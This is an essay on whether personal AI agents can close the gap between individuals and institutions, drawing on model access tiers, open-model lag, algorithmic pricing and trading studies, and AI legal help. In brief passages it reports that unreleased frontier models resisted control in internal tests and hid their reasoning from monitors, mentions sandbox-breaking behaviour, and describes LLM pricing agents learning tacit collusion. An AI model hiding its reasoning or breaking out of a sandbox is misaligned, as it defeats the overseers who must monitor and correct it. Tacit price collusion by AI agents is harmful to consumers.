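This assumes that nobody finds a mathematical shortcut. A large quantum computer would provide one for some common methods of agreeing on a key, though replacements exist. In practice, stealing the key is usually easier than breaking the encryption. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) describes a new warning that appears when an administrator has set someone's browser to record its encryption keys. Other software could use the recorded keys to read all of that person's encrypted web traffic. A criminal can also trick the user into handing over the message itself, however long the key is.

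Few conflicts have anything like an encryption key. Encryption takes little compute because the user knows a number that the attacker doesn't, can make it as hard to guess as she likes, and loses nothing if the attacker gets halfway. It is just as useful to institutions, so a landlord can use it to keep its file of signed rents away from every tenant's agent. A tenant can encrypt her notes about the highest rent she would accept, but she still has to tell the tribunal what she thinks the flat is worth, and the landlord's agents can read that and reply.

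## How far the public's models trail those of institutions

The landlord might reply using a better model than the tenant can get. In Anthropic's market for used goods, the stronger model changed the price by about 12% or 13%, so a tenant with a weaker model could be at a disadvantage even with as much compute as her landlord. Whether she has to use a weaker model depends on what she can pay and who her opponent is.

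### Five levels of access

In December 2026, AI models reach people in roughly five ways.

| Level | Who can use the models | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory only | The developer's own staff | Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Selected organisations | Approved companies, researchers and governments | Claude Mythos 5.2, GPT-6 Cyber |
| Paid | Anyone who can afford it | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon |
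| Free | Anyone who signs up | Gemini 4 Hydrogen's free tier |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, Muse Glimmer |

A landlord normally buys from the third level, and the tenant can too. A Google AI Pro subscription, which includes Argon, costs $20 a month, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. So a person who pays for a subscription isn't behind most companies. People are behind if they rely on a free plan or their own computer, or if their opponent is a government agency or an AI laboratory.

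Nobody outside the laboratories can measure how far the public's models trail theirs. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who describe unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. The sources are anonymous, but some of the models' work is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

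### Why developers hold models back

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 150 organisations from April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). In June it released a successor in two versions, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, and that people could use its hacking skills to cause serious damage. Fable, the public version, therefore passes requests on some topics to a weaker model. Mythos has fewer of these safeguards, and at first only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

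This arrangement limits the tenant very little. Anthropic said in June that the safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer interruptions with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. For a rent dispute, her model is as capable as a bank's Mythos. But if she asks Fable to test her home network for weaknesses, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead.

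OpenAI also keeps some hacking capabilities from the public. In September, according to Axios, it limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a specialised model released on 5 November to a few vetted customers. OpenAI wants security researchers to find and fix flaws before attackers do.

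Google temporarily withheld a whole model from the public. When it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it gave access only to governments and other partners it had vetted through its Fairwind programme. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* adds that these partners may not share or resell their access. Google also pitches Argon for legal and financial work, so an ordinary law firm had to wait about two weeks with the rest of the public. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, then announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, although Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that people on the free plan still couldn't use it.

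Governments can also decide who gets a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that the US government approved the model's first customers. OpenAI agreed to this but said it shouldn't become "the long-term default". That same month, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic complied by taking both models offline within days of their launch. An English tenant who had started a rent application with Fable would have had to finish it with something else, though she could have kept using a model she had already downloaded.

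### Zuckerberg's objection to withholding models

In the essay Meta published in August, Zuckerberg writes that "the most dangerous scenario" for the balance of power is laboratories keeping powerful models for themselves. He argues that no other system could check such a model, however responsible the laboratory's reasons. He also thinks people need hacking skills to secure the many smaller systems that no large company looks after.

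He proposes instead that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of a model during training, so that officials could repair important systems without delaying the public release. But he accepts that the government may sometimes need a period of advantage with new systems, which is more or less what Fairwind gave it. His disagreement with Google may only be about how long that period should last.

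Meta also offers different levels of access to its models. Anyone with a suitable computer can use Muse Glimmer. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports only that Meta has promised developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Meta could also withhold a model, since its board will approve the safety criteria for each release. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes that elect that board (Daly, *The Future is for Everyone Meta*).

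The argument about smaller systems is somewhat persuasive. Firefox users benefit from Mythos without having access to it, but many of the volunteer-run projects that Mozilla's Bobby Holley worries about get no help from it.

The argument about laboratory-only models is harder to judge because their developers worry about controlling them as well as about misuse. Mills's sources say the strongest models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. If that is right, releasing them would give people powerful agents that might not be loyal, and Zuckerberg's balance depends on loyal ones. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

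Some employees want to stop releasing frontier models altogether. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise in which outsiders would get products for business, science or mathematics, but not the full model behind them. A company could buy the business product, but it isn't clear what a tenant would buy.

### Measuring the delay

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no model then available was clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. When the open-weight model had to score higher than every model available on the earlier date, the average gap was six months.

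The average gap in the scores was 8 points. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Kimi K2.6 shows why the estimates differ. When it came out in April 2026, it scored 151.6, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5, which was eight months old, and 153.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old. The difference from Gemini 3 Pro was well within the scores' margins of error, so whether Kimi had caught up with it depends on whether a slightly lower score within those margins counts as catching up.

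Four months is probably too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions their developers can't prepare for. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. But private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and if those companies run the models badly, the gap looks larger than it is. More importantly, Epoch AI can only score models that have enough public results, so the comparison leaves out any models the laboratories are keeping private.

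Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which covers GLM 5.3, puts the delay on hacking at six to seven months. AISI tested GLM 5.3's predecessor, GLM 5.2, and found it about four months behind on narrow tasks and seven on long simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM 5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

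Most of these open models are far too big for a home computer. For those that fit, Epoch AI's latest estimate, from August 2025, was that a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI warned that the real delay might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. If the range still holds, the tenant's own computer can now run a model about as good as, or perhaps a little better than, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

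The delay could also grow if laboratories stopped releasing their best models, because competitors could no longer train their own models on the answers. This kind of training is called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing it with Claude, and Zuckerberg wants the law to protect the practice.

### What a few months are worth

A delay of a few months matters little for ordinary use. A model that could fill in a tribunal form in June can still do so in December. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the same coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic made its fortune. A person who waits a few months for the same ability loses only what she could have done with it in the meantime.

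Waiting doesn't help in a contest, because the opponent's model improves too. Suppose a year of progress adds 200 Elo rating points and each doubling of compute adds 60. The last column of the table shows how much more compute the side with the older model would then need to match its opponent.

| Delay | Rating gap | Weaker side's chance | Extra compute needed to draw level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
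| 2 weeks | 8 | 49% | 1.1 times |
| 4 months | 67 | 41% | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | 100 | 36% | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 200 | 24% | 10 times |

The 200-point figure is invented, and the true figure for rent disputes may be much smaller. But on these numbers, Argon's two-week delay hardly mattered, and even a year's delay does less harm than a thousandfold gap in compute, which left the weaker side with a 3% chance of winning.

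An average rating gap is a poor guide to contests that reward whoever is first. A lead of a hundredth of a second can decide who gets a trade, and a month's lead can decide who gets a patent. A model that finds a flaw nobody else has found gives its owner a way into every computer with that flaw until someone repairs it.

In security, the delay in public models can protect individuals. Attackers often prefer open models because nobody controls access to them and their safeguards are easy to remove. If open models are six months behind, Mozilla has six months to use a closed model to find flaws in its software before attackers can download an equally good one. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that this head start is shrinking, since AISI previously measured a delay of six to ten months. So the tenant might be safer if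 open models were further behind, provided that the people who write her software have the best models and she installs their updates.

### Falling prices

A model is little help to someone who can't afford it, but the tenant's draft would cost her very little compared with the tribunal's £47 fee. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written. If the tenant's agent reads 25,000 tokens of messages and writes 30,000 tokens, most of them reasoning, the draft costs $1.40. With Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, at $1.50 and $4.50, it costs 17 cents.

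Prices are also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that a given level of benchmark performance gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, because of competition, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. But much of the progress at the top has come from models that cost more to run. Astra's solutions to Erdős problems, for example, cost up to $1,384 each. New abilities therefore tend to appear first at prices that only institutions pay regularly, and reach individuals later. The wait is

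years until affordable = log(price today ÷ budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)

For someone with $240 a year:

| Price of the work today | If prices fall 10-fold a year | If they fall 5-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2,400 | 1 year | 1.4 years |
| $24,000 | 2 years | 2.9 years |
| $1 billion | 6.6 years | 9.5 years |

The last row extrapolates the trend much further than the data support, but for expensive work, the delay due to price is still much longer than the few months by which open models trail closed ones. The delay also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that between April 2023 and March 2025, prices at equal performance fell more than tenfold, but by different amounts for different tasks.

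### Subscriptions and business accounts

Consumers usually pay a fixed monthly fee for a limited amount of use. Google's more expensive consumer plan, AI Ultra, starts at $100 a month. Companies can pay by the token and can usually get higher limits as they spend more.

Argon's price doubled at the end of November, to $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. At that price, $20 buys about 28 drafts of the tenant's application, or about eight hours of writing from an agent that produces 35 tokens a second without stopping. Zuckerberg promises everyone an agent that works "24/7". Running one on Argon at that rate would cost about $1,800 a month for the writing alone. A subscription may allow more use than the price per token suggests, because many subscribers use little, but a $20 plan seems unlikely to cover that much.

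Business customers also have more ways to spend their money. Anthropic offers up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Companies with a Claude Enterprise contract can also use Mythos 5.2 to scan their code without the verification that other organisations need.

The largest discount is for sending the same material again. The provider can reuse work it has stored, and Anthropic then charges 20 cents per million tokens instead of $8. Suppose the landlord's file of achieved rents is 100,000 tokens long. The landlord pays 80 cents for its agents to read the file the first time and two cents each time after that, as long as the provider keeps it stored, so reading it for all 4,000 flats costs about $81. Four thousand tenants who each had a file of that length read from their own accounts would pay $3,200 in total,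 about 40 times as much, for the same model at the same list prices.

### Zuckerberg's compute auction

Meta's auction would be another way to buy more compute than the free version offers. Zuckerberg says it would give everyone the lowest possible price and direct compute to the uses people collectively value most.

Daly, a software consultant, replies that auctioned goods go to whoever pays the clearing price, the price at which demand matches supply. He argues that the wealthy will get more compute if it is scarce enough to auction, and that there is nothing left to auction if it is abundant. He also objects to using the word "access" for both a free recipe planner and the compute needed to discover a drug.

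Suppose Meta has 100 hours of agent time to sell one evening. A company wants 80 of them and would pay up to $10 an hour. Sixty people want one hour each and would pay up to $2. The clearing price is $2, so the company gets its 80 hours and only 20 of the 60 people get an hour. If the company wanted all 100 hours, none of the people would get any. With 150 hours for sale, everyone would get what they wanted, and the price would fall to Meta's minimum.

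So Daly is right that bids don't measure need. One of the people who lost might have been facing eviction and bid $2 because that was all she had. But his argument is too simple in another respect, because compute can be scarce at noon and abundant at three in the morning. A tenant with weeks to prepare her application could let her agent wait for a cheap hour, and Anthropic already halves its prices for work that can wait. Someone whose agent is bidding for a flat can't wait and would have to pay the noon price.

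An auction isn't obviously worse for poor people than the present system. Fixed prices also exclude those who can't pay, and they don't fall when the chips are idle. The free version matters more to someone with no money to bid, and Zuckerberg doesn't say how much compute it would include.

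## What trading and pricing algorithms did to individuals

Fast traders had an advantage on stock exchanges long before AI companies sold speed, so stock markets offer some evidence about what happens to people who can't buy it. Shops and petrol stations later adopted software that tracks competitors and changes prices throughout the day. Few individuals had comparable tools in either market, and researchers have measured part of what that cost them.

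### A race for one stale quote

A market maker is a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell a share and earns the difference between its two prices, called the spread. Suppose one is offering to sell 200 shares at £10.00 each when the price of a contract that tracks the whole stock market jumps. The shares are now worth £10.01.

1. The £10.00 offer is out of date, or stale, and every fast firm's computers notice this at almost the same moment.
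2. The market maker sends the exchange a message to cancel the offer, while four other firms send orders to buy at £10.00.
3. The exchange deals with messages one at a time, in order of arrival.
4. If the cancellation arrives first, nothing happens. If an order to buy arrives first, that firm makes £2 and the market maker loses £2.

This is called latency arbitrage. Latency is the delay before a message arrives. If all five firms are equally fast, the market maker loses four races in five, at an average cost of £1.60 per race. It gets the money back by widening its spread, so everyone who trades pays a little more, including someone buying shares for a pension.

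Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the exchange. None of the five firms knows anything that the others don't. Even if they had identical equipment, one message would come first and win the £2, so each firm has a reason to pay for slightly more speed. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides that draws on their work, adds that this spending doesn't eliminate the opportunities, so the firms spend more and more to compete for about the same prize.

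### About 53p on £10,000

Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade, so researchers couldn't see who had lost a race. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) uses the messages between trading firms and the exchange, which include the exchange's replies to firms that were too late. The data contain 2.2 billion messages and cover the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015.

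Trading firms raced each other 537 times a day, or about once a minute, to trade the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London. Most often, the winner beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms won 82% of the races, and the average race was worth about £2.

The prizes were small, but the races made up about a fifth of all trading. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the prizes totalled about £60 million a year in the UK and about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). They extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks of trading in London, and it leaves out bonds, currencies and other assets.

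The cost came to 0.0053% of the value of all trading outside the races, or about 53p on a £10,000 purchase of shares. Someone who bought and sold £10,000 of shares every trading day would have traded £5 million in a year and paid about £265. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that ordinary households needn't worry about this cost when they plan their savings, although it matters to large investors.

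Households also gained from computerised trading. Until the 1990s, people on trading floors handled most transactions, and the move to electronic markets clearly made trading cheaper. Most of that saving seems to have come by the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over millionths of a second. So the race for speed probably did much less than automation in general to make trades cheaper for small investors.

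Index funds let individual investors avoid most of this competition. An index fund buys the shares in an index and mostly holds them, so it doesn't need to react to news before anyone else. If a fund trades 5% of its holdings in a year, someone with £10,000 in it pays less than 3p that year towards the races to trade first. The fund still relies on other investors to work out what each company is worth, but people who put money in it benefit from that research without having to outdo those investors.

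### A market that ignores millionths of a second

Cramton and colleagues propose that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect all the orders that arrived during, say, a tenth of a second, then process them together at a single price.

In the earlier example, the market maker's cancellation would nearly always arrive in the same tenth of a second as the orders to buy, and the exchange would remove the stale offer before the auction. A lead of 10 millionths of a second would help only if the news came in the last 10 millionths of a second of the interval, which is one ten-thousandth of it. If the cancellation came too late, the four buyers would compete on price and bid the shares up towards £10.01.

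Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading by 17%. They point out that the few firms that profit from this arbitrage have a strong reason to oppose any change.

A similar rule could help in other situations where personal agents might have to race. If a landlord lets a flat to the first suitable applicant, an agent that replies in one second beats one that takes an hour, but the delay doesn't matter if the landlord collects applications until Friday and then chooses. Batching removes only the advantage of speed, so an institution that used its extra compute to value the flat or the shares more accurately would still have an advantage.

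### Learning not to compete

In the stock market, fast firms mostly took money from slower traders. In shops, pricing algorithms can hurt customers by making sellers compete less.

Suppose two petrol stations each earn £100 a day at a high price and £60 a day at a competitive one. If one undercuts the other, it earns £150 a day until its rival cuts its price too. Both then earn £60 a day for five days before prices recover. If the rival takes five days to react, the station that undercuts gains £250 and then loses £200, so undercutting is worthwhile. If the rival reacts within a day, the station gains at most £50 and still loses £200. Faster reactions can therefore keep prices high even if the owners never speak to each other.

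Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether algorithms would discover this by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and updates it by trial and error. Two such programs competed in a simulated market. Each could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the previous round. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate. The experiment measured

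profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain was between 70% and 90%. If the monopoly profit for the petrol stations above were £100 a day, they would earn £88 to £96 instead of £60. When one program cut its price, the other punished the cut with low prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Programs with no memory couldn't punish price cuts, and their prices stayed close to the competitive level.

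At a typical setting, the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle down, or 97 years for a shop that changed its price every hour. They began raising prices much earlier, though, and real pricing software can train on old data. The result shows what such algorithms can learn but gives little indication of how soon they would learn it in a real shop.

### Faster repricing

Prices can also rise when the algorithms follow fixed rules and don't retaliate against price cuts. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked the prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers that sold them. Two retailers could change a price within an hour, one changed prices daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday mornings. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

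Fast retailers may push prices up even when they charge less than slow ones. Suppose a slow shop charges £12 and considers cutting its price to £10. It knows a fast shop will respond with £9.50 within the hour, so the cut would win few customers. The slow shop stays at £12, and the fast shop can charge £11 and still be cheaper. Both prices may be higher than if the two shops had set them at the same time.

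Brown and MacKay estimate with a model that these differences in speed raised average prices by 5% and the retailers' profits by 10%, and left customers 4% worse off. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, they find that one fast firm can raise prices on its own, even if its rival cares only about short-term profit and couldn't collude.

Even a small online shop could afford to reprice this quickly. In a 2021 letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown describe a service that charged sellers $79 a month for hourly repricing and $249 a month to react within 90 seconds. Customers had no corresponding service to buy, because the higher prices came from the way the shops reacted to each other.

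### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) is the first large study of what happened when real businesses adopted pricing software. The software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day and quicker reactions to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test.

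Stations that adopt new software might also have better managers or busier roads. To separate the software's effect from the effects of these differences, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted it, because headquarters may help all its stations get the software, whatever the conditions at any one of them.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that adopting pricing algorithms raised stations' margins by about 15%. In markets where all of the two or three stations adopted them, margins rose by almost 40%. After adopting, stations in those markets became quicker to match a competitor's price cut, but no quicker to match a price rise.

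The 2020 draft of the study has further evidence that competition was the cause. Margins did not rise significantly at stations without local competitors, or in markets where only one of two stations adopted the software. Where both adopted it, margins began to rise only about a year later, as one would expect if the algorithms had to learn. However, the researchers inferred which stations had the software and never saw its code, and they know of no direct evidence that any company broke the law.

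The draft equated a 12% rise in margins with 1.5 cents a litre. At that rate, a 15% rise would be about 1.9 cents a litre, or 94 cents on a 50-litre tank. Someone who filled up twice a month would lose about €23 a year, and perhaps €55 where every station had adopted a pricing algorithm.

An app that finds the cheapest station would save drivers only part of the extra cost, because all the local stations may have raised their prices. Germany already requires stations to publish their prices. That makes comparison easy for drivers, but it also gives pricing algorithms data to train on and lets each station see immediately when another undercuts it.

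Competition law offers drivers little help either. Clark and Ershov explain that in most countries it targets explicit agreements, so firms that independently adopt pricing algorithms would usually be acting legally. They suggest that regulators test them in simulated markets and flag any algorithms that punish price cuts.

### Language models that set prices

Language models can arrive at high prices without hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told pairs of models in everyday language to maximise long-term profit. The instructions didn't mention cooperation or reveal that the competitor was a computer. The models quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level, and an August 2026 update reports the same result with GPT-5.2.

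Small changes in the instructions had a large effect. When the instructions repeated that long-term profit mattered, profits came close to the monopoly level. When they mentioned that lowering the price could increase sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. When the researchers inserted written reasoning about avoiding price wars from one session into another, the model set much higher prices, so this reasoning seems to be part of the cause of the high prices.

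*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, because the impatient agent gains more from undercutting. However, Fish and colleagues still found high prices when they gave the firms different kinds of pricing agent, and when they told the models to put less weight on future profits.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that prices depend a lot on how a firm sets up its agent. It studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most ordinary learning algorithms ended up with prices close to cost, which qualifies the Q-learning result. Language models that were given their rival's past prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high. Models that received only a summary of results and updated their plans every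 25 or 50 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves.

A regulator who read only the instructions, or knew only which model a firm used, could therefore miss the problem. Some companies already use these tools. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace.

### Prices for one person

Companies can also use algorithms to charge each customer a different price based on data about them. Suppose one person would pay £200 for a train ticket and another would pay £90. A company that had to choose one price would charge £200 and sell one ticket. With personalised prices, it could also sell the second person a ticket for £85, which leaves that person better off and the first no worse off. But if the second person would pay £120, the most profitable single price would be £120, and personalised pricing could cost the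 first person up to £80 more. Economic theory therefore doesn't settle whether customers gain or lose overall.

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published early findings from documents it had demanded from companies that sell pricing tools. Together, these companies had at least 250 business clients, and their tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. The commission's staff gave hypothetical examples of how the tools could be used, but didn't measure how much more anyone had paid.

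Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, got closer to a measurement that December. They had more than 400 volunteers look up the same groceries at the same time on the delivery service Instacart. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was sometimes 23% above the lowest. Instacart said it had varied the prices at random, without using personal data, and it soon stopped doing so. The test showed that a shop can charge people different prices without their noticing, but not that Instacart charged more to people willing to pay more.

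EU law requires online sellers to tell customers when an automated system has personalised a price. New York passed a similar law in 2025, which requires the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Neither law requires sellers to disclose what anyone else paid. A personal agent could make such a notice more useful by requesting the price again without logging in, or by comparing it with quotes that other people's agents had received. Either check would take hardly any compute.

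### Sending an agent to shop

Direct evidence that AI shopping agents lower the prices people pay is still scarce, but the allergy medicines suggest how much a simple agent might save. A customer who always bought from a retailer that updated its prices weekly could have saved about 23% by switching to the one that updated most often (£10 instead of £13), and an agent would only have had to check five websites to find the lower price.

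The saving might shrink if everyone did this. Slow retailers would lose their customers, which would give them a good reason to buy faster software. Brown and MacKay show that prices can go as high as a cartel's when every seller has an algorithm that reacts to the others.

In the market that Bichler and colleagues studied, every sale went to the cheapest seller, which is roughly what would happen if every customer had a perfect shopping agent. Some language models still kept prices high. The petrol example shows why. If agents sent every driver to the cheaper station, undercutting might earn £190 a day instead of £150, but it would still lose money if the other station reacted within a day.

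*Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso on what he calls "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents. For example, a platform might learn which position on a page an agent favours, while a seller learns which product descriptions it prefers. The customer could get a worse deal even though the two companies never agreed on anything.

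A seller can also keep the agent out, as Amazon has tried to do with Perplexity's. Germany's petrol stations can't do this, because they have to publish their prices. Germany could try to stop stations from watching each other's prices by releasing them to drivers immediately and to competitors a day later. That would be hard to enforce, since a station could check current prices on a driver's app.

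### How high prices can go

In both markets, individuals' losses had limits that didn't depend on their own computing power. Investors could buy an index fund and rarely trade. Shoppers had some protection because even a perfect cartel earns less if it raises prices above the monopoly level. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, a product that cost £1 to make sold for about £1.47 under competition and a little over £1.90 under monopoly. Better algorithms could bring the sellers closer to £1.90, but they could not profitably go beyond it.

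That limit is higher for things people can't easily do without, such as housing. By 2023, tenants and others had filed more than 20 lawsuits in the United States against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to Clark and Ershov, the plaintiffs claimed the software let landlords coordinate on higher prices. New York has since banned software that coordinates rents between landlords.

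If English landlords coordinated their rents like this, the tribunal would protect tenants much less, because it bases its decisions on the rents of similar flats, which would already be too high. A tenant's agent could find every comparable flat in the city and argue the case perfectly, and the tenant would still pay the inflated rent.

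## Whether AI legal help evens the odds in court

The tenant in that example loses because landlords influenced the evidence long before she reached the tribunal. The legal scholar Marc Galanter explained advantages of this kind in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (Grossman, Kritzer and Macaulay, 1999) calls it perhaps the most influential article in the study of law and society. Galanter looked first at the parties to a case, then at rules and judges. In a later *Afterword*, he described "one-shotters", who go to court only occasionally, and "repeat players", who fight many similar cases over time. The tenant is a one-shotter, while a landlord with 4,000 flats, an insurer or a debt collector is a repeat player.

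A repeat player, meaning a party that is often in court, knows the procedure and keeps records before any dispute begins. It can also choose which cases to fight, settle the ones it might lose, and work to shape the rules. A personal agent can supply much of the procedural knowledge and save every message and photograph from the first day of a tenancy, but it can't choose among cases when its user has only one.

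The hardest advantage to remove is an institution's ability to choose which cases to settle. Suppose a clause in the landlord's standard lease is probably unlawful, and one tenant has an excellent $5,000 claim over it. If she won a ruling that the other 3,999 tenants could rely on, the landlord might owe nearly $20 million more. It would willingly pay her $50,000 to settle, and a loyal agent should tell her to accept. The clause would then stay in everyone else's lease, and the landlord could wait for a tenant with a weaker case and try to get a favourable ruling. Her agent's loyalty therefore wouldn't stop the landlord from influencing the law on such clauses.

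Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead* explains that Galanter asked whether the "have-nots" could achieve reform by acting together. Agents would make it easier to find other tenants with the same clause, but one tenant would still have to turn down the $50,000.

*A Classic at 25* (1999) disputes Galanter's account, arguing that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation, or even that the "haves" come out ahead there. If that is right, the skill of each side's lawyer may matter more than Galanter thought, which would support Zuckerberg's claim that a superintelligent lawyer for everyone would make justice fairer.

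### People who have no lawyer

According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), American state courts receive about 20 million civil cases a year, and in roughly three-quarters of them at least one side represents itself. In New York eviction cases in the early 2010s, 98% of tenants had no lawyer.

The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that, in the places with data, more than 70% of debt-collection lawsuits over the previous decade had ended in default judgments, in which the plaintiff wins because the defendant didn't respond.

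Even a modest agent could matter a lot in debt lawsuits. Suppose a collector sues 100 people and 70 of them never answer. If 15 of the 70 have a good defence, perhaps because the debt is too old or belongs to someone else, an agent that noticed the court papers and filed a correct answer could help all 15, at a cost of a few cents per person. If the collector had no documents to prove the debt, its extra compute wouldn't help much.

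### What trials of legal help have found

Help with forms isn't always enough, though. In *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013) studied tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts court. All the tenants could get limited help, such as advice on completing forms, and the researchers randomly chose some to be offered a lawyer for the whole case. About two-thirds of those offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. Their similar trial in another Massachusetts court found no clear difference, so how much a lawyer for the whole case helps seems to depend on the court.

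An AI that drafts a tenant's answer but does nothing more resembles the limited help in those trials. An agent that followed the case to the end would be closer to a lawyer, but it still couldn't question a witness or negotiate in the corridor.

AI helps people who already know some law. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) had 127 law students complete six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview model, a specialised legal tool or no AI, assigned at random. O1-preview raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140%, but also introduced some invented material. In Chien and Kim's *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, a field study that gave 91 legal-aid workers paid AI tools, 90% said they were more productive. That result is self-reported, and neither study shows how well the tools work for a tenant with no legal training.

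### Twice as many plaintiffs

For about two decades, people representing themselves brought or defended roughly 11% of civil cases in American federal courts, excluding those filed by prisoners. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of these cases rose to 41,490 from an average of 23,210 before ChatGPT.

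Nearly all of the increase came from people who were suing. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 39,167 cases in 2025, about twice the earlier average, while cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The growth has mostly missed the defendants who might gain most from filing a simple answer to the complaint, though these figures exclude state courts, where most debt cases are heard. One reason may be that chatbots respond only when asked, and people who ignore court papers don't ask for help. An agent that read its user's mail could offer help without being asked.

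The study can't prove that AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to each new model at the same time, leaving no comparison group without it. But the rise appeared in 44 states, which makes a local explanation unlikely. An AI detector also flagged 18% of sampled complaints from early 2026, compared with 1% of those from 2023.

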